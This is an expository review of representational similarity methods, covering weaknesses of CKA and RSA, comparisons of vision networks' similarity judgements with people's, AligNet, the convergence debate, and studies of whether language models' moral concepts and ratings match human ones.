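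Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, a good measure should rate the same layer in another network as the most similar. Linear CKA did this 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. An older family of measures, which ignores even more differences between representations, did so 15% of the time at best. The test assumes that corresponding layers really are the most alike. The measures also differed much less on transformers, another kind of network, where they all passed.

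The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt point out in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that widely used measures disagree about whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations.

Some researchers combine fitting with similarity analysis. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* weights a network's features to fit brain data before comparing the distances. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* uses a learned linear transformation to bring a network's activations closer to human odd-one-out choices. Such fitting can reveal information that is not apparent from the raw distances. But a good score after fitting shows that a network's activations could support a human-like arrangement, not that the network already uses one.

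### A network that responds only to backgrounds

Similarity analysis discards the features that produce the distances, so it can't show whether two systems rely on the same ones. Suppose a network responds only to backgrounds, and its test photographs show cats in living rooms, dogs in gardens and trucks on motorways. The network represents a living room and a garden as fairly similar and a motorway as unlike either. The second column of numbers below gives its distances for these photographs. The third gives its distances after the experimenter puts the dog on the motorway and the truck in the garden. People's distances stay the same, assuming that they judge the objects.

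| Pair | People | Background network, usual settings | Background network, dog and truck swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Cat and truck | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Dog and truck | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 1 | −1 |

With the usual photographs, this network matches people perfectly, while the earlier network scored only 0.5. After one swap, the match is completely reversed.

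*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) showed that real networks can do the same. The researchers marked every photograph in a ten-category collection with a pixel whose position indicated the category, as in Malhotra and colleagues' experiment. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them closely tracked the distances between a normally trained network's representations of the categories.

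A second network, trained on these photographs, relied only on the pixel and did little better than chance without it. Yet on the marked photographs, its similarity score with the normal network was almost as high as the score between two normal networks. The score fell sharply when the photographs lacked the pixel, or when the pixel's position was unrelated to the normal network's distances.

The researchers then replaced the normal network with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures in eight categories. They also replaced the pixel with a small white patch. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' distances as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. The monkeys had seen the pictures without patches, so their brains can't have been responding to the same cue.

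In both cases the researchers had copied the positions from the distances they wanted to match, and no ordinary collection of photographs contains a cue designed that way. They addressed this objection in their last experiment, using pictures of faces, bodies and inanimate objects for which human brain scans were available. They placed the pixels by hand in a simple hierarchy, with those for living things near each other and, within that group, those for faces near each other. A network that read only these pixels matched the human scans as well as an ordinary network did. The match was significantly worse when the positions were random.

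Almost any visible property could follow such a hierarchy. Cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in shape, colour, texture and usual surroundings, so a system that used only one of these properties would produce roughly the same distances as a system that used only another. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that misleading scores are plausible in practice. They acknowledge that they have not shown this explains any particular published result. Showing that would require finding the responsible property among the millions of features in natural photographs.

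Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold a form of holism on which a representation is a pattern of relations among items. On this view, the pixel network and the monkeys do represent the pictures alike. But a holist still has to explain why the agreement disappears with a different set of pictures. If sharing a representation also means extending categories to new cases in the same way, the pixel network clearly fails, since it can't classify a photograph without an added pixel.

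### How a few points can decide the score

Another weakness of CKA is that a single outlying item can dominate it, because it is calculated from products of activations. Suppose 1,000 items all lie one unit from the centre of a network's representation, in directions at right angles to each other. A second network's representation is the same, except that one item lies 100 units from the centre. That item's product with itself is 10,000, compared with 1 for each of the others, so it outweighs all of them together. CKA falls from 1 to about 0.03, although the other 999 items have not moved.

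Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out this effect in general. They proved that if a group of items moves far enough in one direction, the CKA between the old and new arrangements approaches a limit that depends heavily on the ratio

ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is now the share of items that move together, or the share that stay in place, whichever is smaller. For one item in 10,000, this ratio is about 0.0001.

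The moved items can be ordinary ones. The researchers took a trained image classifier's activations for 10,000 photographs and moved one whole category further from the others, in a direction that kept the categories just as easy to separate. CKA dropped quickly towards zero, yet the same simple classifier could sort more than 90% of the photographs correctly both before and after the move. Moving a single photograph had a similar effect, but only when it was moved much further.

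CKA can also be too high. Davari and colleagues found fairly high CKA between the early layers of a trained network and those of a network with random weights, even though the two networks' filters looked entirely different. They also retrained a classifier so that the CKA values between its layers formed patterns they had chosen, including a Christmas tree and a carrot. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining and at least 85.3% afterward. They do not reject CKA, and point out that many comparisons may never involve such changes. But a researcher who downloads a finished network may not know whether it has been changed in this way.

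Small samples inflate similarity scores in a different way. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares tables of random numbers, which have no real similarity. The tables have 1,024 items and up to 250,000 columns. When there are far more columns than items, standard CKA still shows similarity, while a corrected version shows none. Comparisons with brains can easily have far more columns than items, because slow scanning limits the number of items and each scan contains many voxels.

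### Simple features crowd out difficult ones

A network may also use a feature reliably even though the feature accounts for very little of the variation in its activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two unrelated facts about a list of 32 ones and zeros: the value of one particular entry, which is easy, and whether four other entries had an odd or even sum, which is harder. The networks learned both perfectly, but in the last layer before the answer, the easy fact accounted for more than half of the variation in activity and the hard one for only about 5%.

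This is partly because networks learn easy features first. When the researchers taught the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, each producing a different pattern of activations, which spreads the variation over more dimensions.

A small example shows how similarity analysis can miss a feature that accounts for little of a network's variation. Four pictures each show two shapes, one picture for each combination of colour (both red or both blue) and shape (matching or different). A network registers both features but gives colour ten times as much variance. The squared distance between two pictures is then 10 if only the colour differs, 1 if only the matching differs, and 11 if both do. This network's squared distances have a correlation of 0.996 with those of a network that registers only colour, but −0.42 with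 those of a network that registers only whether the shapes match. The second figure is hardly better than the −0.5 between the two single-feature networks, which have nothing in common. Similarity analysis would therefore miss that the first network also registers whether the shapes match.

Lampinen and colleagues found that two trained networks that computed the same kind of hard feature could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. The property that dominated a network's representations could also depend on its architecture. When networks had to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in images, colour dominated in plain convolutional networks, while shape dominated in ResNets, which have shortcuts between layers.

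This also complicates the usual standard for a good score. Because brain data are noisy, researchers often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's and treat the result as a "noise ceiling", the best score any model could get. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that some of the activity this fails to predict may reflect real computation that different brains encode in incompatible ways. A network could then reach the ceiling by matching only the easy features that everyone shares. Nobody has established that brains have the same bias as these small networks, but if they do, two people's representations could also appear more alike than they are.

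### Better measures and better experiments

Some remedies change the measure. Ranking the distances between items limits the damage that a few distant items can do, because however far an item moves, its distances can only go to the end of the ranking. Moving one of 1,000 items changes only 999 of the 499,500 distances. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) develops measures based on order alone and tests them in a setting modelled on Davari and colleagues' work, where 98% of the items are left untouched. The maximum distortion that outliers can cause in these measures depends on their number, not their distance.

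Order-based measures can also detect agreement that CKA misses. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows mathematically that two representations can have a CKA close to zero even when all the distances between items are in the same order in both, because CKA also depends on how large those distances are. The paper contrasts CKA with neighbour overlap, which counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations. CKA can therefore fall even when the same items remain most alike in both.

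*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that a local version of CKA, which emphasises nearby items, depended more on the choice of images than linear CKA did. The local version needed about 30,000 images to give stable results, while linear CKA needed 10,000. Researchers can also give each item its own score, as in *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023), to see which items two systems treat differently.

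Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including Procrustes distance. In the example with one distant item among 1,000, Procrustes distance also indicates a poor match (d² is about 1.3 out of 2), but a less extreme one than CKA's near-zero score. Using several measures helps most when they fail in different ways. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem of dominant features, because they found similar biases with measures that depend less directly on the amount of variation. Giving every direction equal weight would not work either, since most directions in a network's activity may be noise.

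The background network's ranks matched people's exactly, so exposing it would have required different pictures, not a different measure. Dujmović and colleagues recommend comparing systems on a wider range of datasets and running controlled experiments that separate properties that usually occur together, as the swapped backgrounds did. They also suggest using images on which two candidate models disagree, such as Golan and colleagues' controversial stimuli. They consider similarity analysis useful for testing explicit hypotheses. For example, a researcher could calculate the distances expected if a brain area responded only to brightness and compare them with the recorded distances.

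Researchers can also test a network more directly by changing its internal activity and seeing whether its answers change. Lampinen and colleagues did this with the two facts about ones and zeros. Pushing the activations along the direction for one fact reversed the network's answers about that fact without changing its answers about the other. The hard fact needed a smaller push, even though it barely registered in the similarity scores.

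Interventions can miss less prominent features, because researchers usually choose what to change with the same tools that favour prominent ones. A strong intervention can also override other mechanisms that normally contribute to the answer. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from behaviour and listing as fully as possible what a system can do. If a network can tell matching shapes from different ones, something inside it must carry that information, even if little of its activity varies with whether the shapes match.

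## How closely do networks' representations match people's, and does the match predict errors?

Many recent comparisons use the odd-one-out task, because people and networks can both do it. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) showed trios of pictures from the THINGS dataset to a wide range of vision networks and counted how often each network picked the same odd one out as a person. A network choosing at random would agree with people 33% of the time. No network could do much better than 67%, because people often disagree with each other. If 60% of people pick the candelabra from a knife, a table and a candelabra, even a network that always picks it will match only 60% of them.

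### Which networks come closest to people

Networks that classified ImageNet images more accurately agreed with human choices only slightly more often (the correlation was 0.10), and larger networks did no better than smaller ones. Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared networks that differed in only one respect. Changing the loss used in training changed agreement with people considerably, while changing the network's design made little difference, even when some designs were much more accurate classifiers than others.

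The loss matters because it determines which pictures a network has to represent differently. Some networks learn without labels, by giving two altered copies of the same photograph similar activations. Networks that also learned to give different photographs dissimilar activations had lower ImageNet accuracy than networks that learned only to match the copies, but they agreed with people more often.

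Training data mattered too. Networks trained on captioned pictures, or on photographs far more varied than ImageNet's, generally came closer to people. Their advantage was clearest after the researchers fitted a linear transformation of each network's activations to human choices about some objects and tested it on others. These networks then agreed with people 60% to 61.5% of the time, about four-fifths of the way from chance to the ceiling. Because the transformation was fitted to human choices, these scores show only how closely the activations can be made to match people's choices.

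The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, yet the networks trained on them matched people about equally well after fitting. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore doubt that larger collections alone would close the remaining gap between networks and people. Networks trained on EcoSet agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet, even though EcoSet's photo categories were chosen to reflect what people encounter in life. A likely reason is that EcoSet has only 565 categories, so its networks learn fewer distinctions.

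The match also depends on the kind of object. Networks represented food and animals well, but sports equipment and objects associated with royalty poorly. Before fitting, the networks trained on captions were among the worst for vehicles, though among the best overall. On trios where people's choices were very consistent, ImageNet networks still made many mistakes, while the networks with the largest training sets made almost none.

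### Adjusting networks to human similarity

Training rewards a classifier for separating categories, but not for arranging them sensibly. It can tell lizards from ferns perfectly while placing them close together because both are green. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, which several of the same researchers published in *Nature* in 2025, reports that a standard network placed lizards near some plants and fruits. The researchers suspected that networks capture fine similarities, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones, such as dogs and fish both being animals.

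Their remedy, called AligNet, uses one network to teach others. They first fitted a linear transformation to a large network trained on captioned pictures, so that its choices resembled people's. This raised its agreement on THINGS from 44% to 62%. They then grouped ImageNet photographs by their similarity in this adjusted network, and made ten million trios with two photographs from one group and one from another. For each trio, the teacher gave every pair a probability of being the most similar:

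p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

Here Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of photographs i and j in the teacher. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The researchers trained other networks to reproduce all three probabilities, not just to pick the most probable pair, so the networks also learned which trios were close calls. A penalty on large changes to the weights helped preserve what the networks had already learned.

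To test the result, 473 people made new odd-one-out choices at three levels. Coarse trios had one picture from each of three categories, fine trios had three from a single category, and boundary trios had two from one category and one from another. The table gives seven networks' average agreement with the majority of the people who judged each trio. As a control, the researchers also trained the networks to copy a version of the teacher that had not been adjusted to human choices. The last column compares one person with the majority of the others.

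| Trio | Original networks | Copied unadjusted teacher | Copied adjusted teacher | Gemini 2.5 Pro | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 44% | 55% | 67% | 61% | 62% |
| Fine | 52% | 58% | 61% | 61% | 66% |
| Boundary | 87% | 91% | 94% | 90% | 89% |

The control shows that human judgements produced only part of the improvement. On coarse trios, copying the unadjusted teacher accounts for about 10 of the 23 percentage points gained, and the human adjustment accounts for the other 13. The human adjustment was essential for one network, DINOv2, whose agreement rose from 57% to 69% when it copied the adjusted teacher but fell to 49% when it copied the unadjusted one.

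The adjusted networks score higher than a single person on coarse and boundary trios. A system that has learned the typical answer can match a majority more often than a person with their own habits does, so the higher scores don't make the networks more human than people.

ViT-L, one of the original networks, shows how little categorisation reveals about the rest of a representation. It matched people on 94% of boundary trios but only 35% of coarse ones, where guessing would give 33%. It therefore grouped pictures into categories much as people do, but its arrangement of those categories matched people's barely better than chance.

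### The dimensions behind the match

An agreement score does not show which properties of objects produce the agreement. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* examines those properties for VGG-16, a widely used classifier from 2014. The researchers fitted one model to 4.7 million human choices and another to 20 million choices simulated from the network's activations. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

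Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly semantic (about what an object is or is for), mainly visual, or mixed, without knowing which dimensions came from the network. Most human dimensions were semantic, such as being food or being an animal. The network had some of these too, but more of its dimensions were visual, such as "round", "green" and "stringy", or mixed, such as "green and organic". Four other networks showed the same tendency. It was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

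The overall correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55. The best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80, but even dimensions with the same label could cover different things. For example, people's animal dimension was high for animals in general, whereas the network's was low for some animals and high for cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals or share their textures.

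The researchers had already highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered most to the network's dimensions, generated pictures to maximise a dimension, and changed objects' colours, shapes and backgrounds. These tests made the dimensions look meaningful. The discrepancies appeared only when the researchers looked for pictures that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse. This is a reason for caution about claiming that a network has a concept because someone can name one of its features.

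The researchers removed the dimensions one at a time and recalculated the probability of each answer to find out which dimensions drove the choices. In a sizeable share of trios, people and the network chose the same picture because of different dimensions, just as one of the two imaginary systems labels bananas by colour and the other by curvature.

Language models differ from people in the other direction. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices each from GPT-3.5, which received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received pictures. They extracted 66 dimensions from each and compared them with 66 from people:

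- **Shared by people and both models:** animals, food, electronics and transport, among others.
- **Found only in people:** mostly visual properties, such as white, red, black, tubular and grid-like.
- **Found only in the models:** mostly narrow categories, such as vegetables, frozen treats, headwear and livestock.

People can have a concept without having a separate dimension for it. They know what vegetables are, for example, but their choices may depend on a broader food dimension. Similarly, GPT-3.5 lacks colour dimensions partly because it was given dictionary-style descriptions of objects, which often leave out colour. Du and colleagues found that more specific descriptions of the pictures brought a language model's choices closer to people's. Gemini was given the pictures themselves and had some dimensions for shape and spatial arrangement, but still none for particular colours.

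The number of dimensions that count as shared depends on the threshold. Using a correlation above 0.2, Du and colleagues counted 38 of 66 dimensions as common to people and both models, but two dimensions correlated at 0.2 share only 4% of their variation. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a human counterpart.

These dimensions also come from the models' answers, which may not reflect how the models arrange objects internally. Du and colleagues checked this with Qwen2-VL, whose activations are public. The similarities implied by its answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while those calculated from its image features correlated at only 0.42. The model may have computed a more human-like comparison after processing the pictures, or learned from text how people usually answer such questions.

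*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reports that the representations language models learned only from text predicted human judgements and aligned with brain activity. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models and people on about 4,442 words and found that the match did not extend to features tied to the senses and movement.

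The dimensions people use to represent objects also depend on the task. People have time to think about what objects are for when they choose an odd one out, but may rely more on visual properties when they recognise an object at a glance. The VGG-16 study therefore shows a difference in judged similarity, but doesn't establish whether the network recognises objects differently from people.

### Do capable networks converge on one representation?

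If networks became more human-like as they improved, these differences might disappear without special training. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared representation as they become more capable, even if they differ in design, training data and type of input. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the reasoning as being that pictures, text and brain activity are all projections of one underlying reality, so systems that model any of them well enough should arrive at the same structure.

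The main evidence that networks' representations are converging is that networks increasingly agree about which items are nearest neighbours. For example, the photographs closest to a picture of a harbour in a vision network tend to have captions that are also close together in a language model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

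Networks could become more alike without becoming more like people, by developing the same non-human features. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* proposes testing whether greater size and other factors that make networks more alike also make them more like brains. They should if brains share the representation that networks are approaching. Muttenthaler and colleagues' results are evidence against this prediction for judgements of similarity, because larger networks matched people's judgements no better than smaller ones did.

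Later, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether the networks were converging at all. It argued that large networks get high similarity scores partly by chance. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best score. Suppose any two unrelated layers have a 1% chance of reaching some high score. With 12 layers in each network, there are 144 comparisons, and the chance that at least one reaches that score is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 76%. With 24 layers in each, it is over 99%. Real layers are not independent, so the actual figures would be lower, but deeper networks still have more chances to get a high score.

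To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one network's activations for a cat might be paired with another's for a truck, and calculated the scores that arise by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the growth in CKA and Procrustes similarity with network size disappeared after this correction, but the growth in neighbour overlap remained. Larger networks' representations are therefore more alike in which items are close together, but not clearly more alike in how far apart the items are.

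*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that the correction itself may have removed the growth in CKA, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the highest score across layers. On this view, it is still unknown whether networks converge on the same overall arrangement. Neither paper disputes the evidence that networks agree on close neighbours.

Two other criticisms concern what the convergence means. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that they were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and in the layers before they settled on an answer. It also reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes much of the similarity to shared design. The high score for untrained models may partly reflect CKA's weaknesses, since Davari and colleagues also found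 fairly high values between trained and random networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, because networks trained on similar data could converge on the same statistical model of that data, including its accidental patterns.

### Correlations between similarity and behaviour

It would be useful to know whether a network that arranges objects as people do also behaves more like a person. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, started with a theory of how similarity should affect learning. In this theory, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it closer to a cat than to a truck?", and a student places the object using those answers. If the student's own arrangement would reverse the answer with probability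 ε, each answer carries

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. This is 1 bit when ε is 0, 0.53 bits when ε is 0.1, and nothing when ε is 0.5. When ε is 0.9 it is 0.53 bits again, because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can turn them around. Learning from a few examples should therefore be easiest for networks whose arrangement is either very similar to people's or systematically opposed to it.

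Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 networks, using over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. As predicted, the most human-like networks were best at learning new categories from a few examples, and networks with middling similarity were worst. The pattern held on three harder sets of pictures. The table gives accuracy for the five networks in each group, ranked by the correlation between human and network similarities.

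| Pictures | Most human-like | Closest to average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial examples | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

These differences exaggerate the role of similarity, because the groups may also differ in general ability. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths controlled for ImageNet accuracy, the correlation between a network's accuracy on natural adversarial examples and its distance from average similarity was between 0.15 and 0.24, which accounts for at most 6% of the variation. Accuracy on these examples was somewhat more strongly related to similarity itself. Distance from the average accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well networks learned from a single example. This relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits,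 which look least like the photographs people had judged.

The theory may also be the wrong explanation for the curve. It predicts the worst performance at 50% agreement, which is chance, but the experiment measured distance from the average network, whose agreement need not be 50%. Differences between families of networks could also produce the same shape. All the networks of one design, BEiT, had very low similarity to people but learned well from few examples, possibly for reasons unrelated to reversed answers.

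All of these tests count how many errors a network makes, but a network can make fewer errors without its remaining errors becoming more like people's. *More Accurate, Less Human* found that vision systems that were more accurate at identifying silhouettes did not necessarily agree more with people's most common answer.

There is little evidence on whether networks with human-like geometry also make human-like errors. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) compared rankings of 42 networks on odd-one-out agreement and on the measures in Brain-Score. Odd-one-out agreement was more closely related to how well a network predicted activity in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of vision, than to other measures of behaviour. The correlations were imprecise, but they give no reason to expect a network that matches people's similarity judgements to match their other behaviour.

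*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) found a clearer link between machines, since pairs that made similar errors generally had similar representations. Two networks with the same design and training data would tend to have similar errors and similar representations, so this link may not hold between a network and a person. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that networks trained on more data make somewhat more human-like errors. Such networks also tend to match human similarity judgements better, so the amount of training data could explain any link between errors and representations when networks are compared with people.

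### What happens when researchers change the geometry

Changing a network's representations and retesting it gives stronger evidence than comparing networks that differ in many ways. The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes a 2023 experiment in which Muttenthaler and colleagues used human odd-one-out choices to reshape networks' representations while preserving the similarities between close neighbours. The reshaped networks matched people more closely and did better on several other vision tasks.

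*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* extended this result with AligNet. It reports that accuracy after a single example per category improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across networks and datasets. The adjusted networks also did better when tested on different members of a category from those in training, such as poodles after Dalmatians. The teacher improved on this test too when the researchers trained it further on its own human-adjusted choices, which suggests that the other networks gained from the human judgements and not only from copying a stronger network.

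Adjusting networks to match human similarity judgements raised their accuracy on natural adversarial examples by 5.6 percentage points on average and 9.5 at most. An adjusted ViT-B with ordinary ImageNet training still got only 15% right, compared with 11% for a similar unadjusted network in an earlier survey and about 90% for people. A version of CLIP reached 50% without any such adjustment, so the kind of training data made much more difference than the human judgements did. Google DeepMind (2025), where many of the researchers worked, described the method as a step towards more "trustworthy AI systems", but it is a small step for the errors that most surprise people.

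These photographs are unaltered, so the gains do not show that a more human-like geometry protects a network against perturbations. Prince and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it would. Their standard and robust networks predicted the responses of monkeys' neurons to ordinary photographs about equally well, though only the robust one had learned to resist perturbations.

AligNet brought networks' uncertainty closer to people's. People take longer over trios they disagree about, so the researchers used response times as a sign of uncertainty. On coarse trios, the correlation between the networks' uncertainty and people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5 after the adjustment. The researchers also found trios on which an adjusted network disagreed with one that had copied the unadjusted teacher, and every participant agreed with the adjusted network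 more often. If networks' uncertainty also matched people's more closely in classification, people who judge a picture's difficulty by their own hesitation would have a better chance of guessing when the network will fail.

None of these studies asked people to make that guess. They measured networks' geometry and accuracy, while the prediction experiments measured people's guesses without comparing how people and the network arranged the same pictures. Glasgow and colleagues came closest, but showing participants nearest neighbours gave them information about the classifier's geometry rather than testing whether they shared it.

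The missing experiment could use AligNet's control. Researchers could take two copies of a network, one trained on the human-adjusted teacher and one on the unadjusted teacher, and choose pictures on which both make the same number of errors. Participants would first judge the pictures' similarity and then predict each network's answers, with hard foils and no feedback. If they predicted the human-adjusted network's errors better, its more human-like geometry would be a plausible reason. If they predicted both networks' errors equally well, something else would have to explain their success, such as visible cues or general beliefs about machines.

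## Do networks' value-relevant concepts match human ones?

The experiments so far compared how people and networks treat dogs, volcanoes and other things that most people would name the same way. AI alignment depends more on value-relevant concepts, which people use to judge what is good, harmful, fair or wanted. People don't agree on how to apply these concepts. If 60% of people call an action unfair and 40% call it fair, a model that always answers "unfair" matches the majority but misses how divided people are.

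Researchers can compare the whole spread of models' answers with the spread of people's answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) did this for choices about kidney exchange, giving each model the same scenarios repeatedly. It found that models and people differ systematically where ethical considerations compete.

Hard moral cases are also rare in training data. ImageNet has over a thousand photographs for a typical category, taken from many angles. A language model's training text often mentions theft and lying, but contains little about dilemmas that nobody has faced yet, including any that AI systems create.

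### From object concepts to value concepts

Someone might still argue from the results on objects:

1. Networks' object concepts largely match people's.
2. They match because networks learn from large amounts of material that people produced.
3. Language models learn value-relevant concepts from material of the same kind.
4. Therefore, their value-relevant concepts largely match people's too.

The first premise is too strong. Networks' judgments about which objects are similar match people's well above chance, but only partly, and they are sometimes based on different properties.

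The second premise leaves out the objects themselves. Cats share fur, ears and a body shape, so a network could group unlabelled photographs of cats. An unfair tax and an unfair referee share no such visible features, and belong together because of how people judge them.

The third premise may be especially plausible for values. People often write about right and wrong, and Xu and colleagues found that language models matched people better on words' non-sensory features than on their sensory and motor features. But people write more about some moral questions than others, and their public writing can differ from their private judgments.

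Even if all three premises were true, they would support a rough match only on cases like those in the training text. The argument gives little reason to expect agreement on unusual cases, so the question needs direct evidence.

### Similar ratings, different reasons

Networks' moral ratings often closely match people's average ratings. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variance in people's average ratings of how appropriate 555 everyday behaviours were.

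Two sets of ratings can correlate highly and still differ greatly, because correlation doesn't measure whether one set is consistently more extreme. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared moral ratings from two older OpenAI models with those from 940 people. The ratings correlated highly across 60 situations but differed clearly in 52 of them. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

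Part of this gap comes from how researchers prompt the models. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) found that models recovered the full range of people's responses better when prompted to estimate how much the responses vary and what share of people would give each one. However, a model can estimate how people's judgements are distributed without using that information in its own judgements.

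New cases are a better test of whether two systems share a concept. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered the meaning of 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies by changing a few words, sometimes only one letter. The table gives average ratings for four of the scenarios, where negative numbers mean immoral.

| Original and reworded action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
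|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him; to shave him | −2.9; +0.5 | −3.9; −3.8 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour; on an elderly mosquito | −2.4; +1.2 | −3.5; −3.3 |
| Stopping a wife from leaving home; from leaving Earth | −3.0; −0.1 | −4.0; −3.7 |
| Breaking a wounded fighter's hand to get information; taking his hand | −2.3; −1.2 | −3.9; −2.6 |

In the first three rows, the change hardly affected the model's rating but reversed or nearly erased people's disapproval. This is the opposite of what happens with a perturbed image, where a change people cannot see alters the network's answer. The model did respond to some changes, as the last row shows. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Some of the new sentences are also so odd that a reader could take them for typos. But Schröder and colleagues found notable discrepancies even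 with Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

People and networks can also reach the same judgement for different reasons. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They compared five models with two published samples of 125 and 742 people, who had rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales.

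Most of the models ranked the physician's character much as people did, rating a physician who reported the fraud above one who stayed silent. But they attributed different motives. In the smaller human sample, reporting the fraud did not change how much people thought the physician wanted to help others (−0.01 points), but it raised the models' ratings of this motive by 0.65 to 3.52 points. People also saw a physician who reported the fraud as more hostile towards colleagues (+0.66), while the models' ratings of hostility changed little or inconsistently.

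People who thought the physician wanted to harm a colleague judged the physician's character less favourably. This link was weaker in four of the five models, but many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale, which can distort such links. If the difference is real, people and models should disagree about a whistleblower who is plainly acting out of spite, even if they agree about others.

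### How models arrange moral concepts

Researchers have also studied the internal representations of language models, usually with Moral Foundations Theory. This theory holds that people's moral judgements draw on distinct concerns for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It predicts that care and fairness will form one group and the other three will form another.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models. They found a direction for care, for example, by subtracting a model's average activations for other scenarios from its average for scenarios about care. They then measured how far Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern lay along each direction.

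In the seven models that had only learned to predict text, all five directions separated the relevant posts from a baseline of ordinary social conventions, but the threshold for separation was low. In the weakest cases, the direction would rank a random relevant post above a baseline post slightly more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers reported results from the layer with the greatest separation, which raises the scores.

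When Yu and colleagues pushed a model's activations along the direction for a moral concern, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. They conclude that models distinguish the concerns in a way that aligns with human judgements. But the people in this study labelled posts and did not judge how similar different wrongs are. Two systems can both distinguish care from sanctity and still differ on whether a betrayal is more like a theft or an insult.

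*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) measures the angles between directions for six moral concerns, which it describes as a form of representational similarity analysis. It too uses the theory's predicted grouping as its benchmark. *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models* compares models with brain activity. The middle layers of several mid-sized models best matched the posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the brain's midline, and also predicted how wrong people rated actions. The paper infers "a shared computational substrate", but similarity analysis cannot establish that, as the network that relied only on a white patch shows.

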